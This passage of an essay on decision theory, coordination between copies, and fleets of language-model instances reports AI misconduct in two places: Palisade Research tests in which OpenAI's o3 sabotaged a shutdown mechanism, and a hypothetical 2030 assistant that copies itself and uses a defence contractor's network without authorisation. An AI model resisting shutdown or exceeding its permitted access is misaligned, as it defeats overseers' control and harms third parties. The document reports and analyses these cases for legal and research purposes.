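A later experiment varied how much the controllers shared. *Decentralized Control and Local Information for Robust and Adaptive Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schilling, Melnik and colleagues, 2021) compared eight designs for a four-legged robot, from fully central to fully separate. The more distributed designs learned faster and eventually performed as well as the central ones. The researchers attributed the faster learning to smaller search spaces and to penalties that gave each leg more specific feedback. On uneven ground not used in training, the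 best design gave each leg its own controller, which also received information from the two neighbouring legs.

Legs are also connected through the body, a link that the controllers in the bit game lacked. When one leg pushes, it moves the body, and the other legs' sensors can register the change. One leg's action can therefore give the other controllers information, much as the first member's choice revealed her bit. This may help explain how separate leg controllers can manage with little direct communication.

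How the controllers learn also matters. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method of the same name and tasks that divide standard simulated bodies among several controllers. An earlier method, MADDPG, improves each controller's action separately while treating the others' as given, which risks the same trap as improving a team's rules one at a time. FACMAC adjusts all the actions together and performed better on these tasks. It also evaluates actions differently, so joint adjustment may explain only part of the gain. Both methods use information from the whole body during training, but afterwards each controller acts on its own observations.

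## Two bodies that run the same algorithm

Two copies of one decision maker have the same procedure for choosing, even if they don't share a body, as a robot's leg controllers do, or a utility function, as the members of a team do. For example, the copies might sit in separate rooms, unable to talk or agree on a plan, with each caring only about its own payoff.

Each copy can cooperate or defect, and both know the payoffs:

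| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 each | player 0, twin 5 |
| Player defects | player 5, twin 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.

### Two answers to the same game

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the action with the best expected effects. A player who follows it reasons that nothing she does in her room can affect her twin's choice. If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, her expected payoffs are:

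Cooperate: 3p

Defect: 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. She defects, her twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

Functional decision theory is the view that one should choose the output of one's decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) introduced it in *Functional Decision Theory* with a version of this game in which twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A player who follows the theory assumes that the same algorithm gives the same output for the same input, so she compares only the outcomes in which both copies make the same choice. She gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she and her twin both cooperate.

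No signal passes between the rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, even if their designs differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on it. Levinstein and Soares conclude in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a player who controls her own algorithm also controls her twin's, because the two are the same.

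Evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, also favours cooperation. It can differ from functional decision theory when an action and an outcome are correlated for some reason other than a shared algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is then bad news because it is evidence of the lesion, so an evidential decision theorist refrains. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute her decision.

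Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the three rules in a similar form, which makes them easy to compare:

Evidential: Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Causal: Σ P(s ‖ a) · U(a, s)

Functional: Σ P(s ‖ δ → a) · U(a, s)

Here s is a state of the world, such as the twin's choice, and δ → a means that the player's algorithm selects a. The single bar gives the probability of s on learning that the player does a. The double bar gives the probability that s would hold if the player did a, or if her algorithm selected a. If the twins are exact copies and the player cooperates, the probability that her twin also cooperates is 1 under the evidential and functional rules but stays at p under the causal rule.

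### When the other player may not be a copy

Suppose the other player is a copy with probability q and otherwise always defects. If the algorithm cooperates, the player gets 3 against a copy and 0 against a defector, or 3q on average. If the algorithm defects, she gets 1 either way. The algorithm should therefore cooperate when q is greater than 1/3. A causal decision theorist defects at every value of q, including 1.

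The threshold depends on what players who aren't copies do. If they cooperate with probability c, the algorithm should cooperate when:

q > (1 + c) / (3 + c)

Against strangers who always cooperate, the threshold rises to 1/2, because defecting against a stranger then earns 5. With the dollar payoffs and strangers who always defect, the threshold falls to one in a thousand.

Here q is the chance that a given player faces a copy, which can differ from the share of games that are between two copies. Suppose that 20 of 100 games are between two copies and the other 80 are between one copy and a defector. The algorithm then runs 120 times, and in 40 of those runs the opponent is a copy, so q is 1/3 although only a fifth of the games are between copies. If the algorithm cooperates, the 120 players running it earn 40 × 3 = 120 in total, and if it defects, they earn 120 × 1 = 120. The forgetful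 driver's odds of being at the first exit came from the same kind of count.

### What the two theories disagree about

Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames describe how agents join into teams, suggested sorting decision theories by three binary questions.

| Theory | How does the agent judge an option? | When does it settle its choice? | What is the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | by its effects | after observing | a physical system |
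| Evidential | as evidence | after observing | a physical system |
| Functional | by its effects | before observing | an algorithm |

An agent that chooses before observing anything picks a whole policy using its initial probabilities, while one that waits picks the best action given what it has seen. Neither twin observes anything before choosing, so this difference can't explain why the causal and functional theories disagree about their game. Both theories also judge options by their effects, if effects include what follows from the algorithm's output. Only the last column can therefore explain the disagreement. A player who kept the causal rule but took the algorithm to be the agent would treat both bodies' actions as results of a single choice, and would cooperate.

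If that is right, it's misleading to say that functional decision theory beats causal decision theory at this game, because the causal theorist is solving a problem with two agents and the functional theorist is solving a problem with one.

To illustrate the problem, a critic of such comparisons invented "genetic decision theory", which defines an agent as a set of genes. Identical twins have the same genes, so they count as one agent, which can cooperate and get 3 or defect and get 1, and therefore cooperates. By its own assumptions, genetic decision theory does better than causal decision theory, but nobody has given any reason to think that genes make choices. Anyone can predict a good result for the players by counting them as one agent, so the predicted payoffs can't justify counting them that way.

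Defenders of functional decision theory reply, with good reason, that identical twins often choose differently. Suppose a woman's twin cooperates 60 percent of the time, whatever she does. Under genetic decision theory, she expects 3 from cooperating, but she gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. She would get 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by defecting. Treating the twins as one genetic unit is wrong because they don't act together. An exact copy in the same situation would make the same choice she does, so this objection doesn't apply to exact copies.

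The critic can accept all of this, because the reply justifies treating the algorithm as a unit by the accuracy of its predictions, without considering the payoffs. The reply also doesn't refute the causal theorist, who can predict that her twin will match her and still deny that her choice causes the match. With exact copies, the one-agent and two-agent descriptions can lead to the same prediction but different recommendations about how to act.

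Some people object to treating the algorithm as the unit, because they think an algorithm is abstract and only physical things such as brains and computers can make anything happen. The calculator example weakens this objection, since anyone who knows the rules of addition can predict both displays without examining either circuit. But a description that is useful for predicting two machines may not be a good account of what a person in one of them can control.

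### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

To find out whether two programs share a procedure, an experimenter has to vary the problem and see whether their choices change together, because different procedures can produce the same choice in a single game. Suppose one program works through the payoffs and cooperates, while another always cooperates. If the payoff for cooperating together falls from 3 to 0.5, the first program defects, even against its own copy, and the second still cooperates.

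Even then the answer may depend on interpretation. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign has its usual meaning there, but the same sums as ours if people there use the sign for positive numbers. The circuits and displays are identical under both readings, so MacAskill concludes that there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the machine runs, and that functional decision theory often gives no definite advice.

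The game removes some of this freedom, because the payoffs depend on what the other body does, whatever it prints. Functional decision theory requires a reliable relation between the two outputs, but they don't have to be the same. Suppose a contrary twin runs the player's algorithm and then does the opposite. If the algorithm selects cooperation, the player gets 0, and if it selects defection, she gets 5, so she should defect.

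MacAskill's version of the objection is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs an algorithm if its states can be matched to the algorithm's steps, and many different matchings are possible. If some part of the US economy happened to match the player's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

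One way to answer him is to limit how much computation the matching can require. Reversing a sign takes much less computation than adding two numbers, so someone who has read one calculator's answer doesn't need to run the other. A matching between the economy and a decision would probably have to list states one by one, and whoever wrote the list would need to work out the decision first, so nobody could learn anything about the decision by watching the economy. Such a limit rules out the most absurd cases, but it leaves open how much computation is too much.

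Partial similarity causes a different problem. Suppose two strangers from the same town make the same choice in 80 percent of games. An evidential decision theorist values cooperating at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so she cooperates. A functional decision theorist first has to know why their choices match. If they learned the same way of thinking through such games, she may cooperate too. If they only grew up with similar levels of generosity, the correlation is like the one between smoking and cancer, and she should defect.

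MacAskill makes this point with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the player to leave a visible $1,000 behind. She might predict well just by knowing that Scots usually leave the $1,000 and the English usually take it. She wouldn't be running the player's algorithm, so a functional decision theorist would take the $1,000 as well as the closed box, even though much of the theory's appeal is that it recommends leaving the $1,000. MacAskill then imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical cause gradually becomes more like a predictor, and argues that a tiny change somewhere in the series must reverse the theory's advice.

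Any rule for choosing between two actions can reverse at a threshold, and the reversal near q = 1/3 is harmless because both options are worth about 1 there. MacAskill's reversal is more troubling because it would happen when a strong correlation suddenly began to count. A player could make the change gradual by treating q as her confidence that she and the other player share a calculation. But that confidence makes sense only if there is a fact about whether they share one, and MacAskill denies that there is.

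### The same algorithm with different inputs

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns one function on the same input, but two real bodies will nearly always see different things. Suppose one twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their algorithm can take the colour into account. It could defect in the red room, for a payoff of 5, and cooperate in the blue one, for a payoff of 0. A copy that doesn't yet know the colour of its room would expect 2.5 from this policy and 3 from cooperating in both rooms, so it should ignore the colour. If the payoff for defecting alone were 7, the split policy would average 3.5 and be better. Copies therefore share a policy, but they may act differently under it.

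Seeing the other player's move makes a larger difference. Suppose one copy moves first and the other sees that move before choosing, with each equally likely to go first.

| Policy | First mover gets | Second mover gets | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooperate first, and answer cooperation with cooperation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate first, but answer cooperation with defection | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

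The top policy is the best one to choose in advance. But a copy that moves second and sees cooperation could get 5 by defecting. If it chooses only after seeing the first move, it will treat that move as fixed and defect, even if it regards the algorithm as the agent. A first mover that expects this will defect too, and both will get 1. To get 3 each, the copies need to act on the policy they would have chosen before either knew who went first.

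A choice that is best when made in advance can look absurd once the situation arises. In MacAskill's most extreme case, a player can take a box containing a bomb, which will burn her to death, or pay $100 for an empty one. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases planted the bomb because she expected the player to pay. Under functional decision theory, the player should take the box with the bomb, since a player whose algorithm chose that box would almost certainly have found it safe and kept her $100. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski defends this kind of choice by the probabilities that held before the predictor acted. MacAskill thinks someone who can see the bomb has no reason to use those probabilities.

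### Schwarz's criticisms

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He describes twins who each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and her twin gets ten years. Schwarz thinks each twin should confess, but admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

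He also disputes the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better, since this depends on how one measures success. For example, suppose that 1 percent of first moves in the game with a first and second mover come out wrong by accident. Among copies that always defect, a second mover gets 5 in the 1 percent of games where it sees cooperation and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04. Among copies that return cooperation and punish defection, a second mover gets 3 in 99 percent of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 2.98.

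After seeing cooperation, though, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 3, and after seeing defection both get 1. The defector does at least as well in both cases, but cooperators see cooperation far more often.

A reader commenting on Schwarz's essay defended functional decision theory by arguing that the situations in which it does worse can't arise with perfect copies or predictors, and are rare with imperfect ones. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect ones in mind. He accepted that selfish followers of the theory often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare theories over a wide range of problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove his test was better.

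In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so the theory implies that he should have them. A causal decision theorist in his position would have a better life because he would not have children.

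The same reader argued that this family is impossible if sons always choose as their fathers did, because the first person in the line had no such father and so no reason to accept the misery. Schwarz again replied that he meant a father whose choice probably, though not certainly, matched his son's, and that he saw no statistical sense in which the theory's followers do better in this case. His example is a real problem for treating the algorithm as the unit, because the unit then includes a father who made his decision long ago.

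A more technical objection is that supposing an algorithm gives a different output for the same input means supposing something mathematically false. If the algorithm selects cooperation, supposing that it selects defection is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to 7000. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement of this kind. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and they acknowledge that this is an open problem.

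Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks the difficulty is smaller than it looks. A player who doesn't know which algorithm she runs can suppose that her algorithm, whatever it is, selects defection. This is possible because she could have had a different algorithm. Only an agent that is certain of its own algorithm, as a program that can read its code might be, has to suppose something impossible. Kocurek argues that philosophers have workable methods even for that case, such as letting the agent reinterpret the terms in its supposition, although nobody has settled which method is best.

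Kocurek's proposal seems to work best when one player is a copy of the other. If the original had had a different algorithm, her copy would have had it too. But if two engineers independently wrote the same program, we have no reason to think that one would have written something else if the other had.

Schwarz also suggests another way to get cooperation, which is to build causal decision theorists who care about each other. If each twin values the other's payoff as much as her own, the table becomes:

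| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Player cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| Player defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the twin does. For this to hold, each twin only has to give the other's payoff more than two-thirds of the weight she gives her own. Schwarz would choose this design for a world like ours, where he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises.

The two designs differ when they meet a stranger who always defects. A player who cares about the stranger as much as himself cooperates, so the stranger gets 5. A selfish functional decision theorist who recognises the stranger as a defector also defects, so the stranger gets only 1. Twins who care equally about each other and themselves are still two agents, though they now have the same goal.

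### An adjudicator that acts through both

People and organisations rarely meet an exact copy of themselves. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on online forums, argues that two agents can coordinate without being copies if both know a much simpler procedure and let it settle some of their choices. He calls the procedure an adjudicator when it is itself an agent. The adjudicator consists of knowledge the two agents share, including the fact that both use it and how much each lets it decide. It runs in both agents and acts through them.

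Suppose two farms draw water from one well. One belongs to a company that grows rice and plans with spreadsheets, and the other to a family that grows olives and plans by discussion. Each can limit its pumping or pump freely. The rice farm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Olive farm limits | Olive farm pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| Rice farm limits | 3, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Rice farm pumps freely | 5, 1 | 1, 2 |

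Each farm does better by pumping freely, whatever the other does. The company can't assume the family will think as it does, because they have different crops, payoffs and ways of deciding. But suppose both have adopted a rule from the local water guide: if both farms follow this rule, choose a pair of actions that leaves both better off than if both pumped freely, and otherwise pump freely.

The adjudicator is this rule applied to the table. It compares the other three cells with the payoffs of 1 and 2 from free pumping. The rice farm would get 0 instead of 1 in the cell with 0 and 6, and the olive farm would get 1 instead of 2 in the cell with 5 and 1. Only the cell with 3 and 4 is better for both, so both farms limit their pumping. Each still decides for itself what to plant, whom to hire and when to sell. The two farms therefore contain three decision processes, which are each farm's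 own and the adjudicator that runs on both.

This arrangement avoids much of the trouble over sameness, because one only has to judge whether a company and a family apply the same short rule, not whether they run the same algorithm. Their inputs also match, since the rule uses only what both farms know. If the family privately hears that rain is coming, the adjudicator can't use that information. The coordinator in team theory has the same limit, but unlike the coordinator, the adjudicator can serve agents with different goals.

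It is harder to explain why either farm should obey the rule. If the rice farm could secretly ignore it while the olive farm followed it, the rice farm would get 5 instead of 3, so adopting the rule would be another prisoner's dilemma. Nesov answers that agents should decide which procedures to adopt and then abide by the results, whatever they are. This describes what successful coordination requires, but it doesn't give a selfish agent a reason to keep the bargain.

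The rule's condition gives each farm a reason to follow the rule if each can tell whether the other is following it. Suppose the olive farm follows the rule and has probability d of correctly detecting whether the rice farm does too. If the rice farm follows the rule and limits its pumping, it gets 3d on average. If it only pretends to, it gets 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d. The rice farm therefore does better by following the rule when d is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent.

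Computer programs could in principle do this detection by reading each other's code. Researchers have described programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that when two such programs meet, both proofs can succeed, so the programs don't have to wait for each other forever. The programs don't have to be identical, and one that cooperates only when it finds such a proof never cooperates with a program that defects, provided its logic is sound. Families and companies have no code to read, so they have to rely on meters, inspections and reputation.

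### Is an agent's will an algorithm?

Nesov also doubts that an algorithm is the right description of what an agent wants and decides. An algorithm is a finite set of instructions, but a running program also takes in data, which can contain more instructions. For example, suppose two copies of a program each carry out the instructions in their owner's letters. If one receives letters about saving money and the other about spending it, their code would still be identical after a year, but it would poorly predict what either copy will do.

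If the letters count as part of the algorithm, the two programs stopped being copies when the first letters arrived. They also keep receiving letters, so no finite description will cover everything they later act on. Nesov thinks that attributing an algorithm to an agent means picking out some finite piece of data and using it to reason about a larger process. This can be useful, but nothing guarantees that the chosen piece is the agent.

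He proposes instead that an agent's will is a growing set of commitments and decisions, with everything else still open. On this view, the two farms share part of their will once both have decided how to use the well, and they can keep sharing it while their other plans change. Copies could likewise come to differ in most respects and still act together on matters they had decided before they separated.

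This suggestion is informal, and Nesov gives no method for deciding which commitments an agent has really made. Twin copies that have just come into existence may have settled nothing about the prisoner's dilemma, so they would have no shared decision to consult. They will still choose alike if they reason alike from the same input, but only the procedure they share explains why.

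## Fleets of AI agents

Many AI systems now run several instances of one language model at once. The instances share the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to text. Unlike the twins in separate rooms, they usually work for the same user and can send each other messages. Each instance has its own instructions and its own record of what it has read and done.

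Often one instance directs the others. The language model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents on complex tasks, according to its developer's description, cited in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). Suppose a system of this size, with every instance running the same weights, has to list reliable suppliers of solar panels in 30 countries. One instance directs the work, 90 search (three to a country), and ten check the results. The director has told the searchers to return as many names as possible, so they include doubtful ones. The director and the checkers aim for an accurate list.

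| Unit counted | Number | What the count includes |
|---|---:|---|
| Weights | 1 | one trained model |
| Goals | 2 | a long list, an accurate list |
| Tasks | 32 | 30 searches, checking, directing |
| Instances | 101 | every separate run of the model |

Each count helps with a different problem. If training left the model with a false belief about safety certificates, all 101 instances may repeat it. A misleading web page affects only the instance that reads it, until that instance passes the claim on. If the three instances searching Chile crash, the director has one task to reassign. Doubtful names keep reaching the checkers because there are two goals, even though all the instances run the same model and work for the same user. Rewriting the searchers' instructions could reduce the two goals to one without changing the other counts.

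### Seventeen copies and one offence

Arbel and colleagues, who are legal scholars and a philosopher, start with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models. Three months later, FBI agents tell the user that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that approved the connection as theirs. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, not counting the other companies' models.

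Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems for the law. "Thin identity" means connecting each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick identity" means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give the systems themselves a reason to behave well. They think the law needs both, because owners can't foresee or monitor every decision their systems make. Employers can't prevent every crime by their employees either, which is one reason the law also punishes employees. For this to work, AI systems must pursue goals and respond to incentives, but they don't have to be conscious.

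They argue that penalties will fail unless the law divides agents up the same way their goals do. Suppose the law let each of the seventeen copies hold $50, and one of them made $200 by fraud. If the copies share a goal, it doesn't matter to them which one holds the money. The guilty copy can pass the $200 to the others, and a court that treats the copies as seventeen separate agents can take only the $50 left in its account, which leaves the group $150 ahead.

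Treating the copies as one agent fails to deter fraud if each copy wants money only for its own task. A court that fined the whole group $340 would take $20 from each copy, and the guilty copy would keep $180 of the $200 it gained. If the court counts the agents correctly, fraud loses money in either case. A group with a shared goal would be $140 worse off after the $340 fine. If a copy acted for itself, the court could take all $250 from it, which is more than it gained.

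Shared weights don't determine whether copies of a model act as one agent or several. If one copy has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to Copenhagen, they may compete for the same budget. Even copies with identical instructions can have goals that are met by different outcomes. A copy whose goal is for the user to get help can leave the work to another copy, but one whose goal is to provide the help itself can't.

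In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Some models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. But this warning also makes the shutdown sound more final. A cleaner test would tell every model that its own instance will never run again, and vary only whether other copies survive.

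### A company run by instances

To avoid counting instances in law, they propose a legal person called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to register, which would solve the thin problem.

An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other instances limited permissions. It might let one of the seventeen copies inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would check that the digital signature on a payment was valid and that the permission covered the payment. The bank wouldn't need to know whether the same instance had signed yesterday's payment.

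This would change who is liable for a mistake. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job. An A-corp couldn't use this defence for a subagent's actions, because the law would treat every properly signed action as the A-corp's own and recognise no separate agents inside it. A victim could therefore recover money from the A-corp even if the instance that caused the harm had stopped running months earlier.

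The owners of an A-corp would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay from their other property if the owners had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Anyone who ordered wrongdoing would also be liable.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve the thick problem without anyone designing a solution. Nearly every goal requires money and computing power, and a manager that shared its key with an instance pursuing other goals could lose both. Managers would therefore share full control only with instances whose goals they trusted, and give others narrow permissions. A-corps that misjudged this would run out of money and disappear, so the survivors would increasingly behave like single agents.

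That is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it relies partly on failures that could hurt other people first. Coherent goals don't guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 can save $3,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the A-corp can lose no more than $50,000, so its own expected loss is $500, which is less than it saves. Wider liability for owners would reduce this problem, and Arbel and colleagues would accept it if experience showed a need.

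### How many opinions ten copies provide

People who run fleets often have several instances answer the same question, or have one check another's work. How much this helps depends on how many independent opinions the instances provide. Suppose N judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is:

σ² · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

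For independent judges, it would be σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore worth this many independent judges:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Twenty are equivalent to about 1.9, and adding more copies never raises the figure above two.

Correlated errors also weaken checking. Suppose a worker and a checker solve the same problem, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a mistake gets through only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a mistake gets through 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a mistake gets through 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 percent of the time.

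Several studies have measured these correlations. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten models that judged other models' responses.

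| Source | Group | Error correlation | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | 0.206 | 3.51 |

The tasks and types of error differ, so the rows aren't a ranking. But within the same study, answers from one model were more alike than answers from different models. *SynthAVE* found a similar gap between judges from the same model family (0.53) and judges from different families (0.34), so a new family added more variety than a new prompt.

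Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that the correlation arises because a model's answers to one question scatter around a value that is usually wrong. The scatter was independent from one instance to the next, so averaging reduces it, but averaging doesn't correct the value the answers scatter around. If the true number is 1,000 and the answers scatter around 10,000, the average of thirty answers will be more reliably close to 10,000. Teams of thirty typically had 1.7 percent less error than a single instance. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

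Models with different weights can also be less independent than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer and found that they gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily make their judgments more independent.

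Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right about 99.99 percent. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included sentences that divided those people, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions.

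*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. If three forecasters each put the chance of an event at 70 percent and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error, even if 70 percent was the best possible estimate. This affects human forecasters too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

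A correlated panel can still outperform each of its members, as the 21-model panel in *SynthAVE* did. But when one member is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote could not identify which one.

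### One agent with the same budget

A fleet of thirty instances uses far more computing power than one instance, so it may do better without any benefit from collaboration. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose to separate the two effects with a ratio:

Γ = performance of the group / best performance of one agent with the same total budget

Suppose one agent solves 50 percent of a set of problems using 1,000 tokens per problem, and a group of thirty solves 66 percent using 30,000 tokens per problem. The group looks 32 percent better. If the single agent solves 60 percent with 30,000 tokens per problem, then Γ is 66/60 = 1.1, and collaboration accounts for only a 10 percent improvement.

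The ratio Γ is a proposal for how to run experiments, and the "best performance of one agent" is hard to establish. If someone later finds a better way for one agent to use 30,000 tokens, Γ will fall even though the group hasn't changed.

The single agent can also use its budget to generate thirty separate answers and average them. This is the same computation as running thirty instances that never communicate, so the result is identical whether an engineer calls it one agent or thirty. The number of agents can affect performance only if they receive different information, have different roles or influence one another.

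Fortuna and Bertalanič tested influence alone. Their instances answered, saw their teammates' answers and revised their own, for three rounds in all. These debates shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent, but the error the instances shared stayed almost the same, so accuracy improved very little.

They compared this with instances that revised their answers without seeing others' answers. On the main set of questions, the final error was 0.008 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger with teammates than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On questions from a school science competition, it was 0.015 larger, with a 95 percent interval from 0.003 to 0.026. The instances with teammates had more text to process, so a smaller budget can't explain why they did no better.

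These results come from models with at most 72 billion parameters, run with extended reasoning switched off. The instances in each of Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams also had the same question and instructions, so they had little to tell each other. In the game with two private bits, the announcement helped because it gave one member new information. The instances searching for solar panel suppliers could also benefit from communication, because they read different web pages.

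### Copies that play games together

Unlike the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, two instances of a language model may choose differently, because the model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose both instances receive the same prompt and each cooperates with probability p. With the twins' payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, each instance expects:

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

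If each instance cooperates with a probability p of 0.7, the two make the same choice only 58 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2.61. The expected payoff is highest, at 3, when p is 1. A developer who trains the model sets p for both instances at once, so the developer should train it to always cooperate with its copies.

The instances share p, but each makes its own random draw, so if one happens to defect, the other is no more likely to. Fortuna and Bertalanič's data are consistent with this. After they subtracted the average error on a question, the remaining errors of two teammates had a correlation close to zero.

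In some games, copies do better by acting differently from one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a game in which groups of instances guessed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The instances didn't know the size of their group or see each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

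Suppose ten instances must each guess a whole number so that their guesses add up to 253. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, such as 250 or 260, so exact copies that never randomised would always fail. They would succeed if seven guessed 25 and three guessed 26, but an instance has no information about which group it belongs to.

Randomness can lead agents to make different choices, as separate coin tosses helped the forgetful driver. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, Riedl found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the model's choices more random, increased the odds of success by about 50 percent. Each additional group member reduced the odds by about 8 percent.

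The main experiment ran 200 groups of ten instances in each of three conditions. In the first, the instances received only the rules. In the second, each instance also received a persona with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. In the third, they received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

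### Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

Riedl then looked for structure in the guesses. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the difference between the group's total and the target, and Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the group's error contains information about the future that the separate guesses don't account for.

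A second test takes pairs of agents and divides the information their current guesses provide about their next guesses into four parts: what only the first agent's guess provides, what only the second's provides, what each provides on its own (redundancy), and what the two provide only in combination (synergy). As an example of synergy, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a light turns on if their choices differ. Either choice alone provides no information about whether the light is on, but the two together provide one bit.

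Both tests found synergy in all three conditions. This evidence comes from pooling the groups. On the first test, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups were significant at the 5 percent level, no more than expected by chance.

A third test, which measured how much information three agents' guesses together gave about the group's next error, distinguished the conditions more clearly. The amount was close to zero when the agents had only the rules (p = 0.97) or only personas (p = 0.85), but clearly positive when they were also told to think about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). In that condition, the third agent's guesses added almost no information to those of the best pair, so the coordination didn't depend on three-way relationships. Agents in this condition also differed from one another most consistently over time.

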